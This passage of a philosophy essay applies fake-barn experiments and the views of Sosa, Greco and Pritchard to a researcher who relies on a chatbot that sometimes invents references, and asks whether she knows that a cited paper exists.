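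Colaço and colleagues also found that participants over 30 gave the house an average rating of 3.64, compared with 4.89 for younger participants. Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, failed to replicate this difference. They collected answers online, using the version in which Gerald had already encountered many façades. They excluded people with a philosophy degree or previous knowledge of Gettier cases. Of the remaining 395 participants, 65.8% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house. Women were more likely to say so than men (72.2% compared with 59.8%).

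Matthews expects people to be less willing to attribute knowledge in realistic cases about deepfakes, because readers have fewer details to fill in, but he does not test this experimentally. Bergenholtz and colleagues tested a related idea by showing some participants a picture of Gerald's surroundings. The picture helped people understand the story but did not significantly change how many said Gerald knew. People who took a subjective view of knowledge were more likely to say that he knew, so some participants may have meant only that he had every reason to feel sure.

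In *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases*, Turri (2017) tested stories in which someone misidentifies several fakes before correctly identifying a real object. Participants still tended to say that the person knew, despite the earlier mistakes, and the results suggested that they based this on the person's ability. This favours competence theories as accounts of how people ordinarily use "know", although ordinary usage could be mistaken or too loose to settle the philosophical dispute.

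The results do not extend to every Gettier case. *Knowledge and Luck*, by Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, distinguishes stories in which a person perceives the thing that makes the belief true from those in which the person perceives a convincing fake. *Knowledge Judgments in “Gettier” Cases*, by Turri, concludes that some cases are obvious examples of ignorance and others of knowledge. The genuine citation resembles the real house, because the paper's existence led the model to name it. The matching reference is more like a convincing fake with a real paper hidden behind it. People might therefore judge the two citations differently, but these experiments did not include a source that produced the fakes itself.

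### How many fabrications, and how far away

Suppose Helen picks one reference at random and correctly believes that the paper exists. The table shows how the verdict changes with the share of invented references, assuming that the model is competent at recalling the paper she picked.

| Invented references | Chance of picking one | Sosa | Greco | Pritchard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 13 | 92% | Animal knowledge | Does not know | Does not know |
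| 1 in 13 | 8% | Animal knowledge | Borderline | Does not know, if one close error is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Animal knowledge | Knows | Disputed, as with a lottery ticket |

Greco's view gives the most natural pattern, because Helen's position improves gradually as invented references become rarer. But "almost always" does not set a threshold, and a single list may be the wrong sample for measuring how often the references are genuine. If the chatbot usually gives genuine references and this list is a rare exception, Helen's method is reliable over a year of use but very unreliable for this list.

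Matthews uses Jesper Kallestrup and Pritchard's distinction between three kinds of environment. A person's local environment contains what actually causes the belief, which here is the genuine reference and the model's recall of it. The regional environment contains what the person could easily have encountered instead, such as the invented references on the same list. The global environment contains what the person normally encounters, such as the chatbot's other lists. Pritchard denies that the person has knowledge when the regional environment contains enough risk of error, even if the local and global environments are free of it.

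These terms don't show where the regional environment ends. If Helen always starts with the first reference on a list, and the genuine one came first, perhaps she could not easily have relied on the invented ones, even though they were on the same screen. On the other hand, every reference on her list might be genuine, while the chatbot would have invented a dozen if she had asked about poor relief instead of schooling. Her way of finding papers may then be much riskier than that one list suggests. Whether those inventions matter depends on how easily she could have asked the other question and whether she would have been using the same method.

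Helen can also change which errors are close. Suppose she makes the same request three times and considers only references that appear in at least two answers. If her results were like those in Naser's audit, where repeated references were far more likely to exist, she could still rely on an invented one, but much less easily than before. Her own competence in choosing would also help explain why she ended up with a real paper.
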